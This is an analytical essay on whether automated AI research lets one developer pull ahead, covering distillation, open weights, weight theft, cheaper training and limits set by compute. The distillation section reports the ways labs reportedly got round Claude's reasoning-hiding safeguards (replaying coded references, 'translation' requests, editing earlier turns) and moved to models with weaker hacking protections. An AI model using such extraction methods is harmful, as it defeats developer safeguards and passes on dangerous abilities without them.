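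Buck and Anders expect the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, because competition forces companies to release models quickly. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and competition would probably prevent it from waiting that long now. They think the advantage could grow again if automated research puts one company clearly ahead, since it would be under less pressure to release anything.

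If they are right, θ would rise as the lead grew, and the lead would then grow faster. Sytsma's model doesn't include this feedback because it keeps every such parameter constant. However, Sytsma notes that followers might try harder to catch up as the gap widened, in which case the gap would become very large but eventually stop growing. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether followers can still use the leader's best models.

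### Measuring θ

To estimate θ, researchers would need to know how much automation has sped up software progress at the leader and at a follower:

θ = 1 − (follower's extra growth ÷ leader's extra growth)

Suppose both companies' software used to become four times as efficient each year, and automation raises this to 16 times at the leader and 8 times at the follower. In natural logarithms, the leader's growth rate rises by 1.4 and the follower's by 0.7, so θ is 0.5.

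Chan and colleagues propose a suitable measure, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. They suggest that companies could report it individually or as an industry-wide total. Only individual figures could be used to work out θ, because the leader and follower can't be compared from a total. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up provides part of the data needed for one company, but no matching estimate exists for a follower such as Moonshot.

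Existing estimates of software progress are too uncertain for this purpose. Epoch AI found published figures ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and its own tenfold guess has an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Some of the estimates also assume that all labs have equally good software at any time, which means assuming that θ is zero. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that if labs with better methods also choose to use different amounts of compute, and outsiders can't observe the methods, the data won't show how much of a model's performance comes from methods and how much from compute. Epoch AI says that, because of this problem, true progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of its researchers had estimated.

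Followers may also gain less than the leader from public methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some improvements are worth more to developers with more compute. In its experiments, switching from an older design to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A follower with a thirtieth of the leader's compute would therefore get only about 56% of the benefit, measured in logarithms, so θ for this one improvement would be 0.44 even with no secrecy. Better espionage or more open publication wouldn't reduce this part of θ. The experiments were tiny by the standards of frontier training, though, so the figure may not hold for real models.

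A follower's progress can also come from its own automated research rather than from leaks. The source doesn't change the size of the gap, but it matters to anyone trying to change it. Researchers could separate the two by comparing followers that can use the leader's models with similar ones that can't, before and after the leader restricts access. They would also have to repeat the measurement, because a value of θ from a period when companies sell their best systems could be far too low for a later period when they keep those systems for internal use.

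## Copying by distillation and release of open weights

The prediction that frontier AI will spread relies mainly on distillation and open weights. Both require another developer to sell access to a strong model or publish its weights, and automated research gives developers new reasons to keep their models private.

### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a stronger model, known as the teacher, first needs tasks to give it. The developer can write them, take them from public collections or reuse requests from its own customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for an expert data analysis with complete reasoning. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

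The developer sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the responses, preferably with the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before it answers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a model little, but the trace can run to thousands of words and show which approach the teacher tried first, where it found a mistake and how it recovered. Qi similarly suggests that in programming, the record of a strong model reading the code, running tests and revising its plan may be worth more than the few lines it finally writes.

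Next, the developer discards bad responses and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. This works like ordinary training on text, except that the student learns to predict the teacher's response to each task. For a response made of T pieces (words or parts of words), y₁ to y_T, training reduces

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | task, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gave to the piece the teacher wrote.

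The last stage is reinforcement learning, or practice on problems with checkable answers. Distillation helps by providing some successes to learn from. Suppose the student tries each problem 16 times. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it will solve about one problem in 600 at least once. If distillation has raised its success rate to one in 20, it will solve more than half of them at least once. From then on, the student improves through its own attempts, without the teacher's examples.

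### What the student learns

The clearest published results come from DeepSeek, which in January 2025 used its R1 model as the teacher for several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the scores on AIME and the easier MATH, both sets of mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
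|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every student scored below the teacher on every test, though the largest came within ten points. The smallest still solved most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Methods for solving standard problems seem to fit into a small model more easily than scientific knowledge does. OpenAI's "mini" models have a similar weakness. They often do worse on tests of factual recall, although people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

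The saving in computing power also depends on the test. Ordinary training would need hundreds of times as much compute as distillation, or more, to match the students' MATH scores, but only several times as much to match their GPQA scores. There is little evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation saves.

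Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective across a broad range of abilities. That is probably too little to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. If distillation made the follower's compute four times as effective, for example, the leader would still have a 2.5-fold advantage.

The teacher model's safeguards don't carry over to a model distilled from it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied responses hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. Anthropic based this on its own experiments but gave no figures.

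### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese labs that want its outputs usually go through resellers. The resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities or stolen payment cards, and often mix the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven developers. The figures below are Anthropic's and are all minimums.

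| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
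| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | no figure | – |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies by total exchanges. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, and Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million a day over three months. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought its transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a reselling service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

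Anthropic had already told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The September figure is five times as high for an overlapping period, so either the traffic rose steeply over the summer or the June count missed much of it. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to train three versions of Qwen.

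Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, returned Claude's answers and kept copies for training. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If this is right, people who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service may sometimes have been testing Claude instead. Tests run on the downloaded weights avoid this problem.

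The US government backed the accusations on 8 September, when several agencies, including the National Security Agency, issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). China's commerce ministry responded the next day, ahead of planned talks (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). It called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

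Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who in June called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Anthropic also named SenseTime in September.

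In defending distillation as normal practice, the ministry did not deny that the companies used it. Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips and has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models. It says it identified the labs from network addresses, account details that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and reports from other companies, but outsiders can't check its logs.

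### How much of the short lag copying explains

Anthropic argued in February that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. But a count of exchanges can't show how much they improved a model. EconoTimes noted that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's AI industry.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from someone at the AI company Zyphra, which itself trains on other models' outputs, argues that people exaggerate the role of distillation. The essay holds that copied data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. DeepSeek showed that this preparation is optional by training one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, although this was less efficient. Chinese labs could also pay human experts to write solutions,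 as American labs do. According to the essay, they copy models instead because it's cheaper and less trouble than managing people.

This argument is weaker because the labs get outside help with their reinforcement learning. Anthropic's September report describes Alibaba using Claude to build the environments in which its models practise, and Xiaomi using it to generate data for reinforcement learning. Earlier, DeepSeek had used Claude to grade its model's answers. The essay lists varied, cheat-resistant environments among the real bottlenecks. A lab that lost access to Claude would therefore lose help with the stage described in the essay as decisive, though it could use its own models or open ones instead.

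The number of exchanges doesn't predict which lab does best. Anthropic counted more than six times as many exchanges for Alibaba as for Moonshot over the same three months, yet Moonshot had the best Chinese model at the end of the year. Perhaps extra transcripts add little after the first few billion words, or perhaps Moonshot's researchers are better. *America First*, a newsletter post about Kimi K3, concludes that Moonshot was borrowing from American models but that this doesn't explain all of Kimi's abilities. It adds that American labs have adopted several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered.

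Lambert, who discussed the question with Denain in September 2026, takes a middle position. According to Epoch AI, Lambert thinks that the amount of text MiniMax may have collected could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but that a developer still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get broad reasoning ability.

Epoch AI's "several-fold" saving allows a rough estimate in months. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a follower that lost a fourfold saving would fall back by

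ln 4 ÷ ln 10 = 0.6 years, or about seven months

Losing a twofold saving would set a follower back about three and a half months. These are one-off setbacks, and a follower could reduce them by paying experts or building better environments. Even so, the smaller one would roughly double Moonshot's lag as of early December. The estimate is also in line with Ahmed (2026), who reported in November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. Ahmed attributed this to export controls and China's chip supply as well as the crackdown on distillation.

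### Why copying is hard to block

A follower can collect far more exchanges than it needs. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its 13 million exchanges with Claude, or about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that length, 4 billion tokens is roughly 520,000 exchanges, which Alibaba could have collected in a little over four hours at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. To keep Alibaba below 520,000 exchanges from May to July, Anthropic would have had to block more than 99% of its requests. Teaching a model to carry out long programming jobs probably takes much more data than teaching it R1's mathematics, which would make blocking somewhat easier.

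Banning accounts has had little lasting effect. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Anthropic has therefore tried to make Claude's responses less useful for training. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace, with a coded reference that Anthropic's servers can use to look up the original. Moonshot and DeepSeek found that they could save this reference and get Claude to turn it back into the full text in a new session. Another lab asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages, and one tried more than 12,000 requests, then built a campaign on the few that worked. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal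 its reasoning.

Hiding a model's reasoning gives less protection against distillation when a copier can train another model on its visible outputs. A customer who asks an AI agent to repair a program needs to see the changes it makes, and those changes are part of what a copier wants. A lab that uses Claude as a grader can train its own model on the scores without seeing the reasoning behind them.

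Followers can also switch to distilling a different model, so one company's defences do little to slow them if a rival sells one that is nearly as good. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable, which has strong safeguards in that area. When the safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model because its staff judged their protections weaker.

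### When the leader keeps its best model

Withholding a model from the public protects it from distillation better than any filter does. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which the general public can use. It restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability.

The restriction didn't keep this class of model off the market for long. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its announcement, described it as a model of the same class with added safeguards. This let Anthropic earn money from most of the model's abilities while holding back some of the most dangerous ones. But distillers could copy the abilities on sale within days. During MiniMax's campaign in the winter, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model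 within 24 hours of its release.

Automated research makes withholding a model more attractive, because a rival with access can use the model to do research as well as distill it. Anthropic's September report says Alibaba used Claude to research model architecture and build its internal development systems. SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation project and then launch and monitor training runs. As Claude gets better at research, such customers gain more from each month of access, and Anthropic would lose more by selling it to them.

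A leader that needs money has a reason to sell its best model, at least while rivals are close enough to take its customers. Withholding the model would also do little to hold back followers then, since they could copy a rival's. A company that was well ahead could withhold its best model and sell an older one that still beat the competition, leaving followers only the older one to copy. Distillation is therefore likely to keep working while several companies share the frontier and to fail once one pulls away, so it is better at keeping frontier development spread out than at spreading it again after it has concentrated.

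The leader could also restrict who can use its models. Anthropic already asks for proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country. The leader could sell its best research model only to companies it had vetted, but it would lose the revenue from everyone else. The more the vetted customers would pay, the more of that revenue it could give up, and a model able to do months of research might be worth a great deal to them.

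*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) gives distillation special attention because it plausibly matters a great deal and is comparatively easy to fix. Its concern is what would happen if American companies agreed to slow down. A follower that relied on copying would slow down with them.

### Why developers publish weights

Companies that publish their models give up most of their ability to withhold them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several motives for publishing. Some companies want AI models to be cheap because they make their money from something people use alongside them. Some researchers regard openness as the basis of science and education, and others don't trust a few companies to govern such a powerful technology. Publishing also puts pressure on competitors. Epoch AI reports that Baidu dropped its commitment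 to closed models after DeepSeek published R1.

Many publishers still want to be paid. The licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that charge others for running the model to sign a separate agreement, with a revenue threshold of $20 million. Meta's Muse Spark Open has a similar clause. The licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review for users with more than $10 billion in revenue. Lambert points out that courts haven't tested most such conditions.

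*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model at any time but can't recall an open one. Copies sit on computers that the developer doesn't know about, so it can't use a licence to get them back, see what people do with the model, remove features or make anyone install a correction. Anyone who removes the safeguards can publish the altered version, and others can then use it without repeating the work. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the company that publishes the GLM models.

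### A researcher for anyone with chips

The owner of a data centre can download a strong open model, run as many copies as its chips allow and have them work on a better model. The owner could do much of this with a rented model, but the seller could watch the work, raise the price or end the contract. Open weights also remove the obstacles to distillation, because anyone who runs a model can read all of its reasoning. For example, training smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs didn't require fake accounts.

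Open models would most help organisations with many chips and few experts. In Cotra's formula, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of research labour and experiment compute. A newcomer with a quarter of the leader's chips and a hundredth of its researchers would therefore make discoveries at 5% of the leader's pace. If equally good AI systems then took over all the research at both companies, chips would also determine the amount of research labour, and the newcomer's pace would rise to 25% of the leader's. A company with a quarter of the leader's researchers and a hundredth of its chips would also start at 5%, but would drop to 1%. Open models would thus help a cloud company or a rich state with new data centres enter the field, and could push out a talented laboratory with little hardware.

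The example favours the newcomer by assuming that open models are as good as the leader's private ones. Tse and colleagues add that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial compute and technical skill, so "anyone" here means well-resourced organisations.

For automating research, whether open models can work with little human help matters more than how close they are to the frontier. Even the best closed models of late 2026 struggled to choose good questions and judge their own results. Once somebody publishes a model that can do research with little human help, every organisation with enough chips could start its own cycle of automated research, and nobody could take the model away. The leader would probably have had such a model earlier, but more developers would be doing frontier-style research, even if all of them were behind the leader.

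### The few who decide what to publish

Only a few companies, such as Moonshot and Amazon, keep open models near the frontier, and developers often change their minds about openness. In July 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay calling open source AI the path forward. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta had reportedly discussed dropping one large open model in favour of a closed one and was expected to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. By October, Meta had released Muse Spark Open. Alibaba, long a leading publisher of open models, showed signs in the spring of moving towards closed releases.

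A developer behind the frontier loses little by releasing its model's weights, because rivals already have something better, and it gains users and attention. It has more to lose as it approaches the frontier. If its model could speed up the developer's own research, releasing the weights would give the same speed-up to every competitor with chips. Open developers may therefore stop releasing weights just as their models become most useful for automated research. A company that earns its money from chips or cloud services would have less reason to stop, because more researchers running its model would mean more customers.

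Open models also depend partly on distillation. *America First* argues that if American companies slowed down, open models elsewhere would probably slow down too. By the same reasoning, a leader that stopped others from distilling its models would also slow the open models that other followers rely on.

Governments may take some of these decisions away from companies. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology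 would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The exemption for public technology suits models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public. A new model, however, isn't public until its developer releases it. If the final rules treat a first release as an export, Beijing could decide model by model whether to allow the weights to be released, while Chinese companies continued to sell access to the same models abroad. Customers could use those models for research, but the company or the government could cut off their access. A simplified licence might be a formality, or it might be used to block the release of the models that can do research on their own.

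American policy is also uncertain. Lambert argued in July that vague federal oversight could soon lead to a clash over frontier open models, or a ban on them (cited in Lambert, 2026, *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*). An American ban would stop companies such as Amazon and Meta from publishing their best models, but it couldn't erase Chinese weights that people had already downloaded.

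### Stolen weights and departing staff

Theft is the only form of copying that works on a model its owner never sells. A thief who obtains the weights of a private research model gets all of its abilities at once, including its full reasoning, without having to train a student model. tilmanr and Schaeffer count espionage among the sources of China's AI capabilities, along with smuggled chips, staff who return from the United States and practice environments bought from American firms. Theft becomes more valuable as leading developers close the other channels.

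Stolen weights go out of date, however. If the leader trains a better model every three months, a thief that steals once will be a generation behind within three months unless it can use the stolen model to help build the next one. The thief also needs enough chips to run many copies of the model. A single theft could still be decisive if it happened just after the leader had built the first model able to do research unaided, because the thief could then start its own cycle of automated research almost level with the leader.

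Knowledge also spreads through people. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less compute. Followers can skip many failed approaches because they know that something is possible, and they can skip many more with help from the leader's former employees.

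But staff move in both directions, and the richest companies usually pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Automated research would probably reduce this kind of leak in the long run, since fewer people would know how the leader's latest methods work. In the short run, it could increase leaks, because a company that replaced many of its researchers with AI systems would send people with recent inside knowledge looking for new jobs, some at its competitors.

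## Cheaper training and the limits set by computing power

A follower that can't copy a leader's model may still match it once training becomes cheap enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Automated research could make costs fall faster, because getting more out of the same chips is the kind of well-defined task that AI systems do best. But developers with large budgets also benefit from cheaper training, so the same discovery can help newcomers enter the field and move the frontier further away from them.

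### One discovery, three budgets

Suppose three developers have training budgets of 1, 10 and 100, and somebody finds a method that makes training ten times as efficient. The table shows each developer's effective compute before the discovery and in four possible situations afterwards.

| Budget | Before | Everyone gets the full gain | The gain is larger at larger scale | Only the largest developer has the method | Only the middle developer has the method |
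|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 43 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The paper assumes that everyone gets the full gain. The middle developer then reaches 100, which only the largest could reach before (the access effect), while the largest reaches 1,000, which nobody could reach before (the performance effect). Each developer is still ten times ahead of the next. If each doubling of effective compute adds an estimated 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index, all three developers gain 15 points and each stays 15 points ahead of the next.

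Faster progress, however, shortens smaller developers' lag behind the leader. If shared methods become ten times as efficient every year and budgets stay fixed, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is a year behind. If automated research raises the pace to a hundredfold a year, the same developer is six months behind. It still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute and never trains the most capable model to date. Automated research whose results everyone shared could therefore bring more developers close to the frontier without increasing the number who advance it.

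The value of a lead also depends on the task. When more efficient training first makes a new ability possible, only the largest investors can develop it, and they may have a monopoly until the next improvement. On tasks where performance has a ceiling, the lead eventually stops mattering. Even then, a leader may keep its customers if it has built its AI into products they already use, as Google did by adding its chatbot to its search engine and office software.

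The paper acknowledges two weaknesses in this model: large investors have raised their spending much faster than others, and they can keep some of their discoveries to themselves. The same method may also be worth more to a developer with more chips.

### Methods that work best at large scale

Earlier research had estimated that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small model. Most of them raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from an older design to the Transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9.

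Much of the missing progress seems to come from methods whose benefits grow with scale. The paper estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012 at the computing power of a typical notable model in 2023. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data accounts for a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, which is tiny by today's standards, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in a decade.

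These two totals imply that each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 2.3 times as large. The fourth column of the table applies this ratio to the new discovery. A method worth a factor of 10 to the largest developer is worth 4.3 to the middle one and 1.9 to the smallest. The largest developer is now 23 times ahead of the middle one instead of 10, and the middle one no longer reaches 100, so the discovery brings no new developer to that level.

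Scale also affects who can make discoveries. A method that works only in large training runs looks unremarkable in a small experiment, so a developer with few chips may discard it. Other ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, described many such ideas, according to Epoch AI. A small developer therefore can't easily tell which of its ideas would work at scale.

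The evidence for these effects is thin. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers roughly a 100,000-fold increase in compute. The work also leaves out reinforcement learning and most of what developers have learned about choosing data.

Better data may explain much of the progress. Epoch AI points out that AI systems improved over about a year in which training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by methods that help only when compute grows. Data can also save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's abilities while using 3% of the compute. If data is the main source of progress, small developers have better prospects, because they can generate training material with somebody else's model. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, so data could also become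 a barrier to entry.

Scale-dependent methods would also weaken the case for a compounding lead. Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, attribute all past efficiency gains to researchers. If some of those gains came from applying old discoveries in larger training runs, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the estimates suggest. Epoch AI notes that some estimates of r err in the other direction by assuming that software improves only threefold a year. Even so, its analysis left the author thinking an explosion of progress was less likely than before.

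### Methods that one company keeps

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate private methods from shared ones. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

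The period effect measures progress that all developers share, while the company effect measures whatever makes one developer's models consistently better than others trained with the same compute at the same time. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent multiple of compute. By this measure, shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute.

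At the frontier, compute raised scores far more than methods did. The best model in the first year of the data, Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which by itself would have raised the log-odds by 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and company effects 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency compared with other OpenAI models subtracted 1.3. Methods mattered more for small models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared and private progress contributed about equally.

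On this evidence, Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. That seems right over several years, but their result explains how the best models improved between 2023 and 2025 rather than why one company beats another at the same moment. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have similar computing power, a twofold private advantage could easily decide who sets the next record, since it is worth about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index, or four months of progress at the 2026 pace.

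The company effects are also a poor measure of secret techniques, because they include the benefits of good datasets and help from stronger models. Compared with small developers, they range from a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek to 60 for Microsoft. Microsoft's figure may partly reflect its Phi models, which Epoch AI mentions as an example of what AI-generated data can do. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 and 9, with errors large enough that both companies may have had no advantage. For many closed models, the study relied on outside guesses of how much compute they used. It also excluded reasoning models, and adding ten of them reduced the estimated role of scale in frontier progress.

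Private methods help incumbents only if incumbents find them. In the last column of the table, the middle developer matches a rival with ten times its budget. Automated research probably makes this kind of catching up less likely, since the company with the most chips can run the most AI researchers. The size of that advantage depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

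A leading company uses most of its research compute on work that never becomes a product. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of released models. If testing every new idea takes a lot of compute, millions of AI systems doing research would spend much of their time waiting for chips. But if good researchers can choose their experiments carefully and learn more from each one, they can partly make up for the shortage.

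Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. With equal weights on experiment compute, K, and research labour, L, the research effort they produce together is

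effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square-root formula that Cotra used. The table shows how much σ matters, and its last column covers a follower with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute.

| σ | Increase in effort from 100 times the labour | Increase from unlimited labour | Labour the follower needs to match the leader's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
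| 2.58 | 35-fold | no limit | 2.5 times the leader's |
| 1 | 10-fold | no limit | 10 times the leader's |
| 0.89 | 7-fold | 325-fold | 24 times the leader's |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold | no amount is enough |
| 0 | none | none | no amount is enough |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they measured compute in operations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable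 from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

The same spending can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models need 100 times as much of it, so a full-scale test that cost $1 million now costs $10 million. A company with the same staff and wages that still runs one such test a year is buying 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, which implies a σ of 2. It is also buying the same number of experiments at ten times the price, which implies a σ of 0.

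Neither estimate is very reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the figure based on operations fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but this result changes from substitutes to complements. The figure based on experiments stayed close to zero or below it in almost every check. However, their only data on research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year, so the number of full-scale experiments each company could run never changes in their data. An estimate near zero is therefore unsurprising, for the same reason as in the example.

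The ratio is doubtful too. One estimate is that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments and other unreleased work, while another puts research at a quarter of the total. These are hard to reconcile, though they probably use different definitions of training. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive.

Chan, Winter and colleagues think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier, but they can already make some predictions from very small ones. If they could predict reliably from runs a thousandth of full size, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to predict from small runs stays constant, but AI researchers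 might improve it. A company could also stop enlarging its models for a while and use each gain in efficiency to run more experiments.

### What a shortage of chips would do to rivals

If experiments are hard to replace, a lead in automated research compounds slowly. Once a company has enough AI researchers to keep its chips busy with good experiments, adding more helps little. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, software progress on a fixed stock of chips can explode only if it would have exploded with human researchers alone, a condition they consider fairly implausible. But the limit can be far off. With σ at 0.89, research effort could still grow 325-fold before reaching it.

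The same shortage protects companies that already own large clusters. With σ at 0.5, a follower with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute can never exceed a fifth of the leader's research effort, no matter how many researchers it has or how good they are. The likely result is a small, fairly stable group of developers with the most chips, rather than one company getting further and further ahead.

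If researchers can easily replace experiments (a high σ), leads compound faster, but a follower with better AI researchers can also match a leader with more chips. With σ at 2.58, the follower could match the leader with 2.5 times as much research labour. That labour would be hard to get, because AI researchers run on chips too. If the follower also has only a tenth of the leader's chips for running AI researchers, each chip would have to do 25 times as much research work as one of the leader's. If its AI researchers were only as good as the leader's, the follower would have a tenth of the leader's research effort, whatever the value of σ.

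A talented but poor newcomer therefore needs labour to be able to replace experiments, and it needs much better AI researchers than the leader has. The second condition is difficult to meet if the newcomer rents its AI researchers from the leader or downloads an open model that everyone else can use. It could train them on its own problems, but a 25-fold improvement would be hard to achieve.

### Whether the know-how is already widespread

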